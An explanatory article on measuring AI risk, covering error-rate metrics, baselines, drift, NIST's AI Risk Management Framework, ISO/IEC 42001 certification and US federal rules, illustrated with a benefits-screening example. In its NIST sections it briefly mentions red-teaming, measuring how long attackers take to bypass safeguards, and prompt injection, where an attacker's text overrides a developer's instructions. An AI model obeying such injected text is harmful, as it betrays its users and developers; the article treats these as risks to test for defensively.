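# How organisations measure AI risk: baselines, recurring tests and audits

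## What it means to measure the risk of an AI system

Measuring the risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting figures on the harm the system could do or is already doing. Companies do this before they release a product. Hospitals, police forces, banks and government offices do it, or ought to, before they rely on a product somebody else built, and again while they use it. The figures help these organisations decide whether to go ahead, add safeguards or withdraw the system. Figures alone are seldom enough for that decision, because they depend on what somebody chose to count and what they compared the count with.

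### Risk and its metrics

Specialists define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, which is narrower than the everyday sense of anything bad that might happen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this definition in its voluntary guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), as does *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety. Some practitioners multiply the two. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 workshop, reports that Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described ranking risks by multiplying an event's undesirability by its probability.

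A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month and buys a program to screen them. The program scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be invalid, meaning the claimant has no right to the money. It flags claims that score 70 or more, and the agency withholds payment on those until a clerk has checked them. Investigators later review all 10,000 claims by hand and find that 9,500 were valid and 500 were invalid. The program had flagged 475 of the valid claims and 380 of the invalid ones, and had let the other 120 invalid claims through.

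For an honest claimant, the likelihood of a wrongful hold is 475 in 9,500, or 5%. The severity is the length of the wait. If each check takes six weeks, those 475 people wait a total of 2,850 weeks. If the agency hires enough clerks to finish each check in a week, the total drops to 475 weeks, even though the program makes the same mistakes. An error rate therefore measures the likelihood of harm but not its severity. Total weeks are also a crude measure of severity, since six weeks without money is a nuisance to a household with savings but may mean eviction for one without.

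A metric is a defined quantity for judging a system, and these 10,000 claims yield several:

- The false positive rate is the share of valid claims that the program wrongly flags: 475 of 9,500, or 5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of invalid claims that it misses: 120 of 500, or 24%.
- Accuracy is the share of all claims that it sorts correctly: 9,405 of 10,000, or about 94%.

Accuracy looks the most impressive of these measures but is the least useful here, because a program that flagged nothing would score 95%. Of the 855 flagged claims that the clerks check, 475 are valid, so 56% of the flags are wrong, even though the program flags only 5% of honest claimants. The two percentages differ so much because valid claims outnumber invalid ones nineteen to one, and a reader who sees either figure should ask what it is a percentage of.

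An organisation must decide separately how much risk to accept, and that amount is its risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe one, leaving it to organisations, their sectors and the law. Suppose the agency will accept a false positive rate of up to 6%. To act before the rate gets that high, it also sets a threshold, a value fixed in advance that triggers a decision. If the rate exceeds 4.5%, a manager must review the program within a week. A rate of 5% would therefore require a review, even though it is within the tolerance. Fixing the threshold in advance guards against the temptation to change it after a bad result.

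For programs that sort things into classes, "threshold" also means the score above which the program raises a flag, here 70. If the agency raises that cut-off to 80, the program flags fewer claims of both kinds, say 190 valid ones and 330 invalid ones. The false positive rate falls to 2% but the false negative rate rises to 34%, so the agency has traded one kind of error for another without improving the program.

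### Three baselines, three verdicts

Whether 5% is a good result depends on the baseline, the reference value with which later measurements are compared. The agency can choose from three baselines: the supplier's test of the same program before release, a study of the clerks who used to screen claims unaided, and the record of the program's previous version. The table applies the error rates from each to the same 10,000 claims.

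| | Valid claims wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Invalid claims missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program now | 475 | 5% | 120 | 24% |
| The program before release | 285 | 3% | 100 | 20% |
| The clerks | 760 | 8% | 150 | 30% |
| The previous version | 190 | 2% | 200 | 40% |

The program has done worse on both measures than it did before release. One possible cause is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or performance relative to its baseline. For example, a large factory may have closed, and the agency now hears from many people with irregular pay records of a kind that was rare in the test. The test may also have been too easy from the start. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory can differ from those that appear in real use.

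Recurring tests help to separate the two explanations. They repeat the same measurement at a set interval or after a set event, such as a software update. If the false positive rate went from 3.1% in the first month to 3.6%, then 4.3%, then 5%, something is changing, though it takes statistics to tell a trend from chance. If the rate was 5% in the first month and stayed there, the supplier's 3% was never accurate for the agency's claims. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked US banks to review each of their statistical models at least once a year, and more often if warranted. A yearly review could miss a rise like the one from 3.1% to 5% for months.

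The program does better than the clerks on both counts, but a fair comparison is harder to make than it looks from the table. The investigators would have to check the clerks' decisions on similar claims by the same method, and an agency that never measured its clerks' performance has only an impression of how good they were. NIST calls for a human baseline where a system replaces or assists people, but acknowledges that this is difficult to systematise because AI systems carry out different tasks from humans and perform them differently. A clerk, for example, can telephone a claimant who has left a box empty. The two error rates can also be equal even though clerks differ from one another in their mistakes and a program may make the same mistake about every claimant who is paid by the day.

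Compared with the previous version, the new one holds up 285 more valid claims and misses 80 fewer invalid ones, so it is an improvement only if one missed claim does more harm than about three and a half wrongful holds. Part of this trade-off comes from the cut-off. With the cut-off at 80, the new version has the same 2% false positive rate as the old one and misses 170 invalid claims, where the old one missed 200, so it is the better program. Anyone comparing two versions should hold one error rate fixed and compare the other, or they may mistake the effect of a setting for a difference in the software.

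It is true that the program has deteriorated, that it beats what came before, and that it strikes a different balance. The right baseline depends on the decision. An agency deciding whether to return to manual screening needs the clerks' figures, while one in dispute with its supplier needs the results of the test before release. The danger is that people pick the baseline after seeing the result. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, observes that users of a model are less likely to challenge an outcome that benefits them. A supplier would presumably cite the comparison with the clerks in the table above, because it favours the program.

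### Reliability and construct validity

So far the investigators have checked every claim, which hardly any agency could do. More often, staff check only the flagged claims, so they learn how many flags were wrong but not how many invalid claims the program missed. To estimate that number, they can check a random sample of the 9,145 claims that the program did not flag.

A sample of 500 would contain six or seven of the 120 missed claims on average. By the luck of the draw, though, it could easily contain as few as two or as many as twelve, and the agency would then put the false negative rate at 9% or at 37%, when the truth was 24% all along. Such a measurement has low reliability: repeat it under the same conditions and the answer changes. A larger sample would help. So would honesty about the spread, and the OCC recommends giving a range of outputs instead of a single figure to avoid "spurious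 precision". (NIST uses "reliability" for something else, the ability of the system itself to keep working without failure.)

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can be perfectly reliable and still lack it. Suppose the agency writes to everyone whose claim the program flags to ask for documents, and records the claim as invalid if they don't reply. The investigators, working from these records, count 380 correct flags. But 95 of those people were entitled to the money and didn't reply because they had moved house, fallen ill or misunderstood the letter. The count is reliable, because another team using the same records would also get 380, but it overstates the number of correct flags by 95.

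With those 95 claims counted correctly, the false positive rate is 5.9%, just under the agency's tolerance, and two thirds of all flags are wrong. The false negative rate also rises, to about 30%, because the program still missed 120 invalid claims and there are now only 405 in total. The program no longer does better than the clerks on missed claims, assuming the clerks' figure is sound. The original metric partly measured whether people answer letters, and because only flagged claimants received one, the mistake could only make the program look better than it was.

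Errors of this kind are common because evaluators tend to measure what is easy to measure, a tendency that Wallach and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind both described at the workshop reported by the National Academies. Weidinger gave the example of chatbots' addictiveness, a neglected risk that is hard to quantify and may do real harm. Wallach added that evaluators look too narrowly at models and too little at complete systems. In the benefits case, the complete system includes the clerk who checks each flag. A false positive becomes a refusal if the clerk always trusts the program, but a careful clerk limits the damage. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University made the related point that a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision.

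A partial remedy is to measure the same thing in several different ways and check whether the results agree, which Wallach called convergent validity. For example, the agency could interview a sample of the claimants who never replied. Disagreement between methods is also informative. Song and colleagues note that different tests of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experimental setup. Where no sound measurement exists, the risk remains unknown, and NIST cautions against treating the missing measurement as a sign that the risk is high or low.

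### Evaluations, audits and the people who carry them out

An evaluation is any structured attempt to find out how a system behaves, and every figure so far has come from one. Engineers divide the work into verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it meets the needs it was built for. Song and colleagues phrase these as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" The benefits program could pass verification by flagging every claim that scores 70 or more, as designed, but fail validation because its scores measure the wrong thing.

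In an audit, an auditor examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports whether it meets them. In certification, a body also issues a formal statement, usually valid for a limited period, that the criteria of a standard have been met. Neither guarantees that the system is good. If the criteria require only that the agency calculate its error rates every month and file the results, an agency that does so will pass even if its error rates are very high.

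Examiners may be external, or they may work for the organisation that built the system or the one that uses it. Internal examiners have the best access, but their findings may embarrass colleagues. To address this, the 2011 bank guidance called for what the OCC termed "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get changes made. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and the incentives are stronger when the challengers are more separate from the developers.

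In a customer audit, the buyer examines the supplier, as the benefits agency might do before it signs a contract. The buyer has a strong reason to be strict but may get little information. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a bank that buys a model may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own models.

In a third-party audit, the examiner neither built nor uses the system and so lacks the most obvious stake in the result, though the examined organisation often chooses and pays the auditor. Access is again a difficulty, and Song and colleagues call for secure facilities where outsiders can test a system thoroughly without exposing the developer's intellectual property. An outside auditor can also lack the influence that effective challenge requires, and independence achieves little if nobody has to act on the report.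 The Federal Reserve now plays down organisational structure and says the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review.

### Origins

US bank regulators set down much of this approach long before the current generation of AI. In joint guidance issued in April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks, besides the yearly review, to compare each model's outputs with what actually happened and to adjust or rebuild a model whose results kept falling outside thresholds set beforehand. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that lets each bank decide how often to validate its models and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that banks will not face supervisory criticism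 merely for departing from the new guidance. It covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy; in November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that mostly concerns those two. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published in January 2023, is for organisations of any size and in any sector, and a notice on its online edition states that a revised version is in progress.

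## The general frameworks: what NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask organisations to measure

NIST's framework and the standard ISO/IEC 42001 apply to any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST's is free and voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published their standard in December 2023, and an organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. Both documents call for regular measurement but let each organisation decide what result is good enough.

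### Measure among NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what organisations should achieve, divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for what and how often it will review its arrangements. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, whom it might harm, how likely and severe each harm would be, and whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers which risks to treat first, whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and how to switch the system off if it does not work as intended.

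In the previous section's example, the benefits agency would notice under Map that honest claimants may have to wait for their money. Under Measure it would find the 5% false positive rate, and under Manage it would hire more clerks or withdraw the program. A risk that nobody noticed under Map will probably never get a metric, which is why NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern and Map. But NIST also says that the list is not a checklist and that users may pick from it.

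NIST divides the Measure function into four categories, which it splits into 22 numbered subcategories. The companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, and its chapter on this function, *Measure*, contains the practical detail.

### Measure 1: choosing what to measure

NIST tells organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document the ones they will not or cannot measure. For some systems, legal categories of high-risk AI partly determine which risks come first. Otherwise, organisations rely on their own estimates of likelihood and severity from the Map function.

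The Playbook suggests recording why a risk will not be measured and which metrics the team considered and rejected. For example, if the benefits agency reports only accuracy, a reviewer who sees that it also considered the false positive rate can ask why it dropped the less favourable figure. The Playbook also suggests defining acceptable limits for performance and what to do when the system falls outside them, and comparing performance before and after release.

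Metrics become outdated, so NIST asks organisations to reassess them regularly. It also asks them to involve internal experts who weren't the system's main developers "and/or" independent assessors. An organisation can therefore satisfy this item with its own staff, without an outside audit, although the Playbook suggests checking that those staff have enough independence, standing and resources to do the job.

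### Measure 2: testing the system

The second category is by far the longest, with 13 subcategories. The first three cover how to run tests. Organisations should document their test data, metrics and tools so that others can repeat the work (2.1). When they test on people, they should protect the participants and choose ones who resemble the population the system will serve (2.2). They should test in conditions similar to actual use and note any remaining differences (2.3).

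**Production monitoring (2.4).** Once a system is in use, the Playbook suggests these actions:

- compare each metric with the same metric from before release, and document the difference;
- run statistical tests to see whether the inputs or outputs have shifted;
- set alerts for shifts and anomalies;
- check outputs against the correct answers as these become known;
- have trained people review unexpected data, and warn users when outputs may be unreliable.

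It names control limits as one tool for spotting anomalies. These mark the range within which a figure would normally stay if only chance affected it. The benefits agency receives about 9,500 valid claims a month. If the program's true false positive rate is 3%, the monthly figure has a standard deviation of √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 9,500), or about 0.18 percentage points. Engineers commonly set control limits three standard deviations either side of the expected value, which here gives a range of about 2.5% to 3.5%. The monthly rates in the previous section were 3.1%, 3.6%, 4.3% and 5%. The second month is already outside the range, but the agency's threshold of 4.5% would not have triggered a review until the fourth.

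In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, which it presents as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

**Validity and safety (2.5 and 2.6).** An organisation should show that the system is valid and reliable and record the conditions beyond which that no longer holds. Developers sometimes use a countable indicator in place of something nobody can observe directly, such as honesty, "hireability" or a propensity to commit crime. The Playbook recommends that they demonstrate construct validity, meaning that the indicator measures what it is supposed to measure. For safety, NIST asks for evidence that the remaining risk is within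 the organisation's tolerance and that the system fails safely. The suggested tests include recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and chaos engineering, in which testers subject a system to extreme conditions to see how it responds. The Playbook also recommends that organisations rehearse their response to incidents and time it.

**Security and resilience (2.7).** Resilience here means the ability to return to normal after an unexpected event, and security also includes protection against attack. The Playbook's main method is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. It suggests tracking the rate of anomalous events, system downtime, incident response times and "time-to-bypass" (how long an attacker needs to get round a safeguard). It also recommends sharing attack patterns with organisations that run similar systems and auditing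 outside suppliers' security. The Playbook treats a supplier's failure to provide security information as a possible warning sign.

**Accountability and explanation (2.8 and 2.9).** Several of the actions here involve recording how often staff override the system, how many complaints arrive, how long replies take, and who decided to go ahead with the system. Where a system gives reasons for its outputs, testers should ask users whether the reasons are clear and separately check whether they describe what the system really did, since an explanation can be easy to follow but wrong.

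**Privacy (2.10).** The Playbook suggests documenting how an organisation collects, uses and discloses sensitive data, controlling who can see it, and monitoring internal queries for patterns that single out one person's record. It also suggests quantifying how easily an outsider could identify someone in a dataset, and names three measures. A table of claimants has k-anonymity with *k* = 5 if every combination of, for example, age, sex and postcode belongs to at least five people. This gives little protection if all five have the same illness, because anyone who knows a neighbour is among them knows the diagnosis. The second measure, l-diversity, therefore requires at least *l* different values of the sensitive item in each group. The third, t-closeness, requires the mix of values in each group to stay within a distance *t* of the mix in the whole table. All three measures apply to tables,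 so they don't show how much of its training data a language model might repeat.

**Bias (2.11).** Here the Playbook is at its most detailed. An organisation should:

- identify the kinds of harm and the groups that might suffer them, including people who belong to several groups at once;
- calculate error rates and other metrics separately for each group;
- look for inputs, such as a postcode, that act as proxies for group membership;
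- consult the people affected about which metrics suit the context;
- define in advance how large a difference is acceptable and what to do if the difference exceeds it.

The same program can pass or fail a fairness test depending on the metric. Suppose that 5% of benefits claims from towns and 10% of those from the countryside are invalid, and that in both places the program flags 5% of valid claims and 76% of invalid ones. The program then satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. But it flags 855 of every 10,000 town claims and 1,210 of every 10,000 rural ones, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal rates of flagging. Both metrics are on the Playbook's list, so an agency that hasn't stated its choice beforehand can claim either result.

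**Environmental impact (2.12).** The suggested indicators are energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions. The Playbook recommends setting a baseline, deciding on acceptable levels and what to do when they are exceeded, and estimating emissions over the system's whole life with a carbon calculator. The simplest calculators multiply the electricity used by the emissions per unit of electricity at the computers' location. The Playbook also warns of rebound effects, in which people use a system more because it is more efficient and cancel the saving. An organisation would need to measure total energy use, not just energy per query, to detect this.

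The last item (2.13) covers whether the metrics and tests in this category work. NIST observes that organisations' own biases affect which metrics they choose, and that people can oversimplify or game those metrics. It recommends reviewing the choices made under all the earlier items.

### Measures 3 and 4: keeping track, and checking the checks

The third category covers tracking risks over time. The Playbook suggests comparing an AI system's risks with those of simpler models and with human performance. For risks that current methods can't measure, it suggests other ways to learn of problems, such as bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting faults.

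Appeals are another source, and NIST wants organisations to build them into their metrics. But the number of appeals is easy to misread. If 475 honest people had their benefits withheld and only nine appealed, the agency may have treated people well, or it may have hidden the appeal form. The Playbook therefore suggests measuring how many people take part in such procedures and how many know they exist.

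Under the fourth category, organisations ask users, specialists and affected people whether the measurements match what they see. The Playbook recommends counting how often staff override the system and documenting improvements and declines against a quantitative baseline. This category overlaps considerably with 1.2 and 2.13, which also concern the soundness of the metrics. An organisation that works through the list item by item will answer much the same question three times, and might do better to hold one thorough review.

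### One complete measurement record

NIST does not provide a standard form for recording all this. The table shows what the benefits agency's record for a single risk might look like.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | People entitled to benefits wait for their money because the program flagged their claims |
| Metric | False positive rate: valid claims flagged, divided by all valid claims. A claimant's failure to answer a letter does not make a claim invalid |
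| Baseline | 3%, the supplier's result before release; the clerks' 8% appears beside it in every report |
| Threshold | Above 3.5%, analysts look for a cause; above 4.5%, a manager reviews the program within a week. The tolerance is 6% |
| Interval | Monthly, and again within ten days of any software update or change in the benefit rules |
| Tester | The agency's internal audit team, which neither bought nor runs the program. An outside statistician repeats the work once a year |
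| Action on failure | Above 6%, the agency pays flagged claims while clerks check them, until the rate has stayed below 4.5% for two months. The head of payments is answerable for this |

To estimate the false positive rate, the testers need to know how many of the flagged claims were valid, which the clerks find out anyway, and how many valid claims there were in total, which the testers can estimate by checking a random sample of 500 unflagged claims. In the previous section, a sample of that size left the false negative rate somewhere between 9% and 37%. Here, the estimated false positive rate stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 5% whether the sample turns up two missed claims or twelve, because missed claims are such a small part of the total. Each record therefore needs its own calculation, since a sample large enough for one metric can be almost useless for another.

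The action on failure removes most of the harm by paying people while they wait, though it does not fix the program's errors and some money goes to invalid claims. An agency might reasonably prefer a different response, but it should choose one before a bad month occurs.

### Who sets the numbers?

None of the figures in the table came from NIST. The framework sets no maximum error rate or minimum testing frequency. The Playbook repeatedly suggests that organisations document "an appropriate interval" for checking a system, but leaves the choice of interval to them.

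One criticism is that the framework is almost impossible to fail, because organisations set their own limits and test intervals. Another agency could set its tolerance at 20%, test every five years and still truthfully report that it follows NIST's guidance. A claimant could not compare the two agencies, and a supplier bidding to both would have no common target. Organisations also have a financial reason to set loose limits, since they would have to pay to meet stricter ones. US bank regulators did set a minimum interval in their 2011 guidance, a yearly review, but dropped it in 2026.

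The argument for letting organisations set their own limits is that the right number depends on the use. A false positive rate of 5% might be tolerable in a system that recommends films but disastrous in one that stops people's income. Companies have made this case to the government. Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, quotes Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, arguing in 2025 that self-assessment gives organisations the flexibility to manage the risks of their own uses. Companies would rather set their own limits, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Limits can also become outdated as technology changes. Schlenoff, who heads NIST's division for AI research, measurement and standards, describes governance approaches designed for predictive AI as "brittle" now that AI agents carry out tasks by themselves. A limit on classification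 errors written in 2023 would be of little use in judging an agent that books the wrong flight.

NIST has continued to add methods without setting limits. By March 2026, it had issued draft guidelines on automated evaluations and separate publications on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring after release (NIST, 2026). In August, it released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework for comment (NIST, 2026). TEVV, NIST's collective term for checking a system, stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives rather than use one-size-fits-all tests. The comment period closed on 6 October.

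The argument from context is a convincing objection to setting a single number for every system. It is a much weaker objection to requiring organisations to publish the number they chose and their reasons, or to setting a minimum for a narrow class of systems that do the same job in the same conditions. NIST could recommend publication without knowing anything about benefits claims. Setting a minimum requires good knowledge of the sector, so it probably doesn't belong in a general framework.

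### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to one type of system or one sector. On 26 July 2024, NIST released its Generative AI Profile for systems that produce text, images and other content. In April 2026, it issued a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

The Generative AI Profile adds a list of 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include confabulation (confident false statements), help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, leaks of personal data, and abusive imagery. NIST then suggests around 200 actions, each tied to one of the framework's subcategories. Under subcategory 2.5, testers should verify the sources and citations in a system's answers before release and during use. Under 2.7, they should red-team it against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's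 or user's instructions. Under 2.12, they should weigh the resources used to train a model against those used each time someone runs it.

The Profile also warns about construct validity. Developers often report that a model has passed a professional licensing exam, but NIST cautions that success in a test designed for humans does not guarantee validity or reliability in the field concerned. For example, a bar exam doesn't test whether candidates would cite invented cases in court filings, because examiners had no need to test people for that. A high mark therefore reveals little about whether a model would do so.

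The Profile still sets no limits. An organisation that follows it will count its chatbot's false citations, for example, and then decide for itself how many are too many.

### The Metrology Center

Knowing that one should measure security is some way from having a formula for it. NIST maintains an online catalogue, the Metrology Center, to close that gap. (Much of the site now refers to "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to refer to AI. NIST attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

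Each entry covers a metric or a measurement method. It gives a name, a working definition, the trustworthy characteristics in the framework that it relates to, the stages of a system's life when it applies, its main use in testing, and references to the research behind it. Some entries also list software tools. For instance, the entry for "Attack Success Rate (AI Security)" defines it as the percentage of generated adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool a system) that the system misclassifies. The entry lists the metric under "Secure & Resilient", for use while building, using and deploying a system, and cites two papers.

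A second entry with nearly the same name, "Attack Success Rate (AI Privacy)", is the fraction of test cases in which an attacker correctly links a person's identity or sensitive attributes to a model or dataset. A supplier who advertises "an attack success rate of 2%" could mean either measure, and a system might do well on one and badly on the other. Having the definitions side by side makes it easier to ask which one the supplier means.

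Other entries define a metric but leave much of its interpretation open. "Compliance Rate" is the percentage of prompts with which a model complies. A high rate is good if the prompts are ordinary requests but alarming if they ask for help with a crime, so the figure can't be interpreted without knowing the prompts. "Cohen's d" is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, *d* = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) ÷ *s*. Unusually for the catalogue, its entry includes thresholds of 0.2 for a small difference, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. These are statistical conventions for describing size and don't indicate how much risk is tolerable, since a "small" difference in credit scores can still mean that many people are refused a loan if it falls near the cut-off.

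Anyone with a free account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can submit an entry to the catalogue. Each submission is a single structured text file that takes about half an hour to prepare with NIST's guide, and the review is public. NIST states that listing a metric does not mean it endorses the metric or considers it suitable for a particular purpose. The catalogue will help the benefits agency define its metric, but the agency must find its baseline, threshold and interval elsewhere.

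### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST also tests models itself, and in July 2026 it added a programme called the AI Technology Evaluation. In a road map dated 24 July, NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral third party's test on data that the public has never seen. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment and runs the models there to prevent contamination. If a model's training data includes the test questions, the model may reproduce the answers from memory, and its score is then a poor measure of how it will handle new material.

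Participation is voluntary and has two tracks. Data providers contribute an original dataset and a task to perform on it, and learn how leading models do on a problem they care about. Model providers submit a model and see how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST publishes the results on a leaderboard that lists each model by name, with its scores and measures of their uncertainty.

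The programme started with three tests and the results of one model. All three tests involve analysing images. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists their subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the start of the evaluation period as August 2026. NIST plans to expand in four phases towards hundreds of tasks, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

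The programme is so far of narrow use for measuring risk. It can give buyers an independent baseline for a model's performance, which they would otherwise have to get from the seller. But its scores measure how well a model does a task, and the harm from a mistake depends on where an organisation uses the model. NIST's *FAQs* caution that the programme has too few tasks for anyone to expect similar performance on new data. For example, a hospital that wanted to know how well a model reads its own scans would learn little from the genomics score.

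### The revision of NIST's framework

NIST is rewriting the framework on which all of this rests. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, directs the institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a note now at the top of the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

How much this will change the measurements depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. A literal reading would remove Govern 3, which covers prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It would not obviously affect the core's measurement items, since Measure 2.11, on "fairness and bias", and Measure 2.12, on "environmental impact and sustainability", use none of the listed terms. A broader reading could remove both, along with the Playbook's advice on greenhouse gases and parts of the Generative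 AI Profile, whose 12 risks include threats to the integrity of information.

NIST has not yet published the revised framework. In March 2026 it listed the revision among its coming work, and in August its website described it as in progress, without giving a date. NIST will update the Playbook once the framework is finished. Until then the 2023 text remains current. Because the framework is voluntary, organisations may keep measuring bias and emissions whatever NIST decides about the two items, and some will have to because laws require it.

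### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

NIST does not certify anyone against its framework, but ISO/IEC 42001 was written for certification, so its requirements use "shall" where guidance would use "should". They cover an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to control its AI.

The standard's ninth clause, on measurement, requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, which methods to use, and when to measure and analyse the results, and to keep evidence that it did so. The organisation must carry out internal audits at planned intervals, using impartial auditors, to check whether its routines meet both the standard and its own rules, and whether people follow them. Senior managers must then review the whole system at planned intervals, taking account of the measurements and audit findings. When the organisation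 discovers that it has broken a requirement, it must correct the fault, look for the cause and check that the remedy worked.

"Planned" means that the benefits agency could choose to measure its false positive rate every month or every year, and it would again set its own tolerance. But under ISO/IEC 42001, unlike NIST's framework, someone from outside checks whether the agency kept to its plan.

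Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates, usually on a three-year cycle set by ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard that covers audits of all kinds of management systems. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors examine the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they return to check whether the system works in practice. If the organisation passes, they carry out a surveillance audit of part of the system at least once a year, and a full recertification audit before the three years are up. A certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate when an organisation persistently fails to meet the requirements.

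The quality of these audits depends on the auditors, and someone experienced in inspecting factories may not recognise a badly designed test of a language model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, therefore adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, covering what audit teams must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. The general rules for certification bodies already forbid them from consulting on management systems, so that they don't audit their own work, but the audited organisation still chooses and pays its certifier.

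A certificate covers only the management system, because that is all the auditors examine. At the benefits agency, they would ask to see the measurement record, a sample of the monthly results, and proof that a manager reviewed the program in the month the rate passed 4.5%, but they would not recount the claims. An agency with high error rates could therefore pass, and one whose program wrongly flags only 1% of honest claimants could fail because it lacks records. To prevent confusion, the certification rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibit organisations from putting the certification mark on a product, or on a laboratory's test report, in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

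The certificate is still useful to a buyer. An organisation that has to show an outsider its monthly figures every year is more likely to produce them, and a supplier with working routines for correcting faults is a safer choice than one without. But a certificate has a scope, which at a large company may cover only one division or service. A benefits agency whose supplier presents a certificate should check whether the scope covers the screening program, and then ask for the program's error rates.

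## Choosing what to test first: US federal agencies and the EU AI Act

NIST leaves organisations to decide which of their risks are most significant. A government that wants all its offices, or all the suppliers in its market, to choose the same way needs a written rule. The White House has one for federal agencies' own use of AI, and the European Union has one for AI systems sold or used in its territory. Under both, people sort systems mainly by purpose, before anyone measures an error rate.

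### The US rule: "high-impact" uses

The US rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo usually cited as M-25-21. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued it on 3 April 2025.

Each agency must first make an inventory of its AI uses. It does this at least once a year, sends the inventory to OMB and publishes a version of it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers systems in development, on trial, in use and recently retired, whether the agency built them or bought them. Twenty everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, need only a collective entry. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to file an inventory, and most research is exempt.

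The agency then decides which uses are "high-impact". A use qualifies if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. A use can qualify even if a human oversees the decision.

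Vought also lists 15 groups of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. These include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

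For high-impact uses, an agency must follow seven minimum practices, three of which involve measurement. Before deploying a system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in real use. If the supplier won't share the code or the model, the agency can query the system and observe its answers, or send the supplier test data and get the results back.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment that compares the system's expected benefit with the agency's existing process, which is in effect a baseline. The assessment also covers data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must keep monitoring for changes in the system, its data or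 its surroundings.

The other four practices are operator training, human oversight, a chance to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. Vought set no maximum error rate, sample size or testing interval, so agencies are as free to choose these as they are under NIST's framework. But agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all seven practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't follow them.

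Small, short pilots are exempt from this if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified.

### The 2025 inventory and the April 2026 deadline

The combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies classified 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

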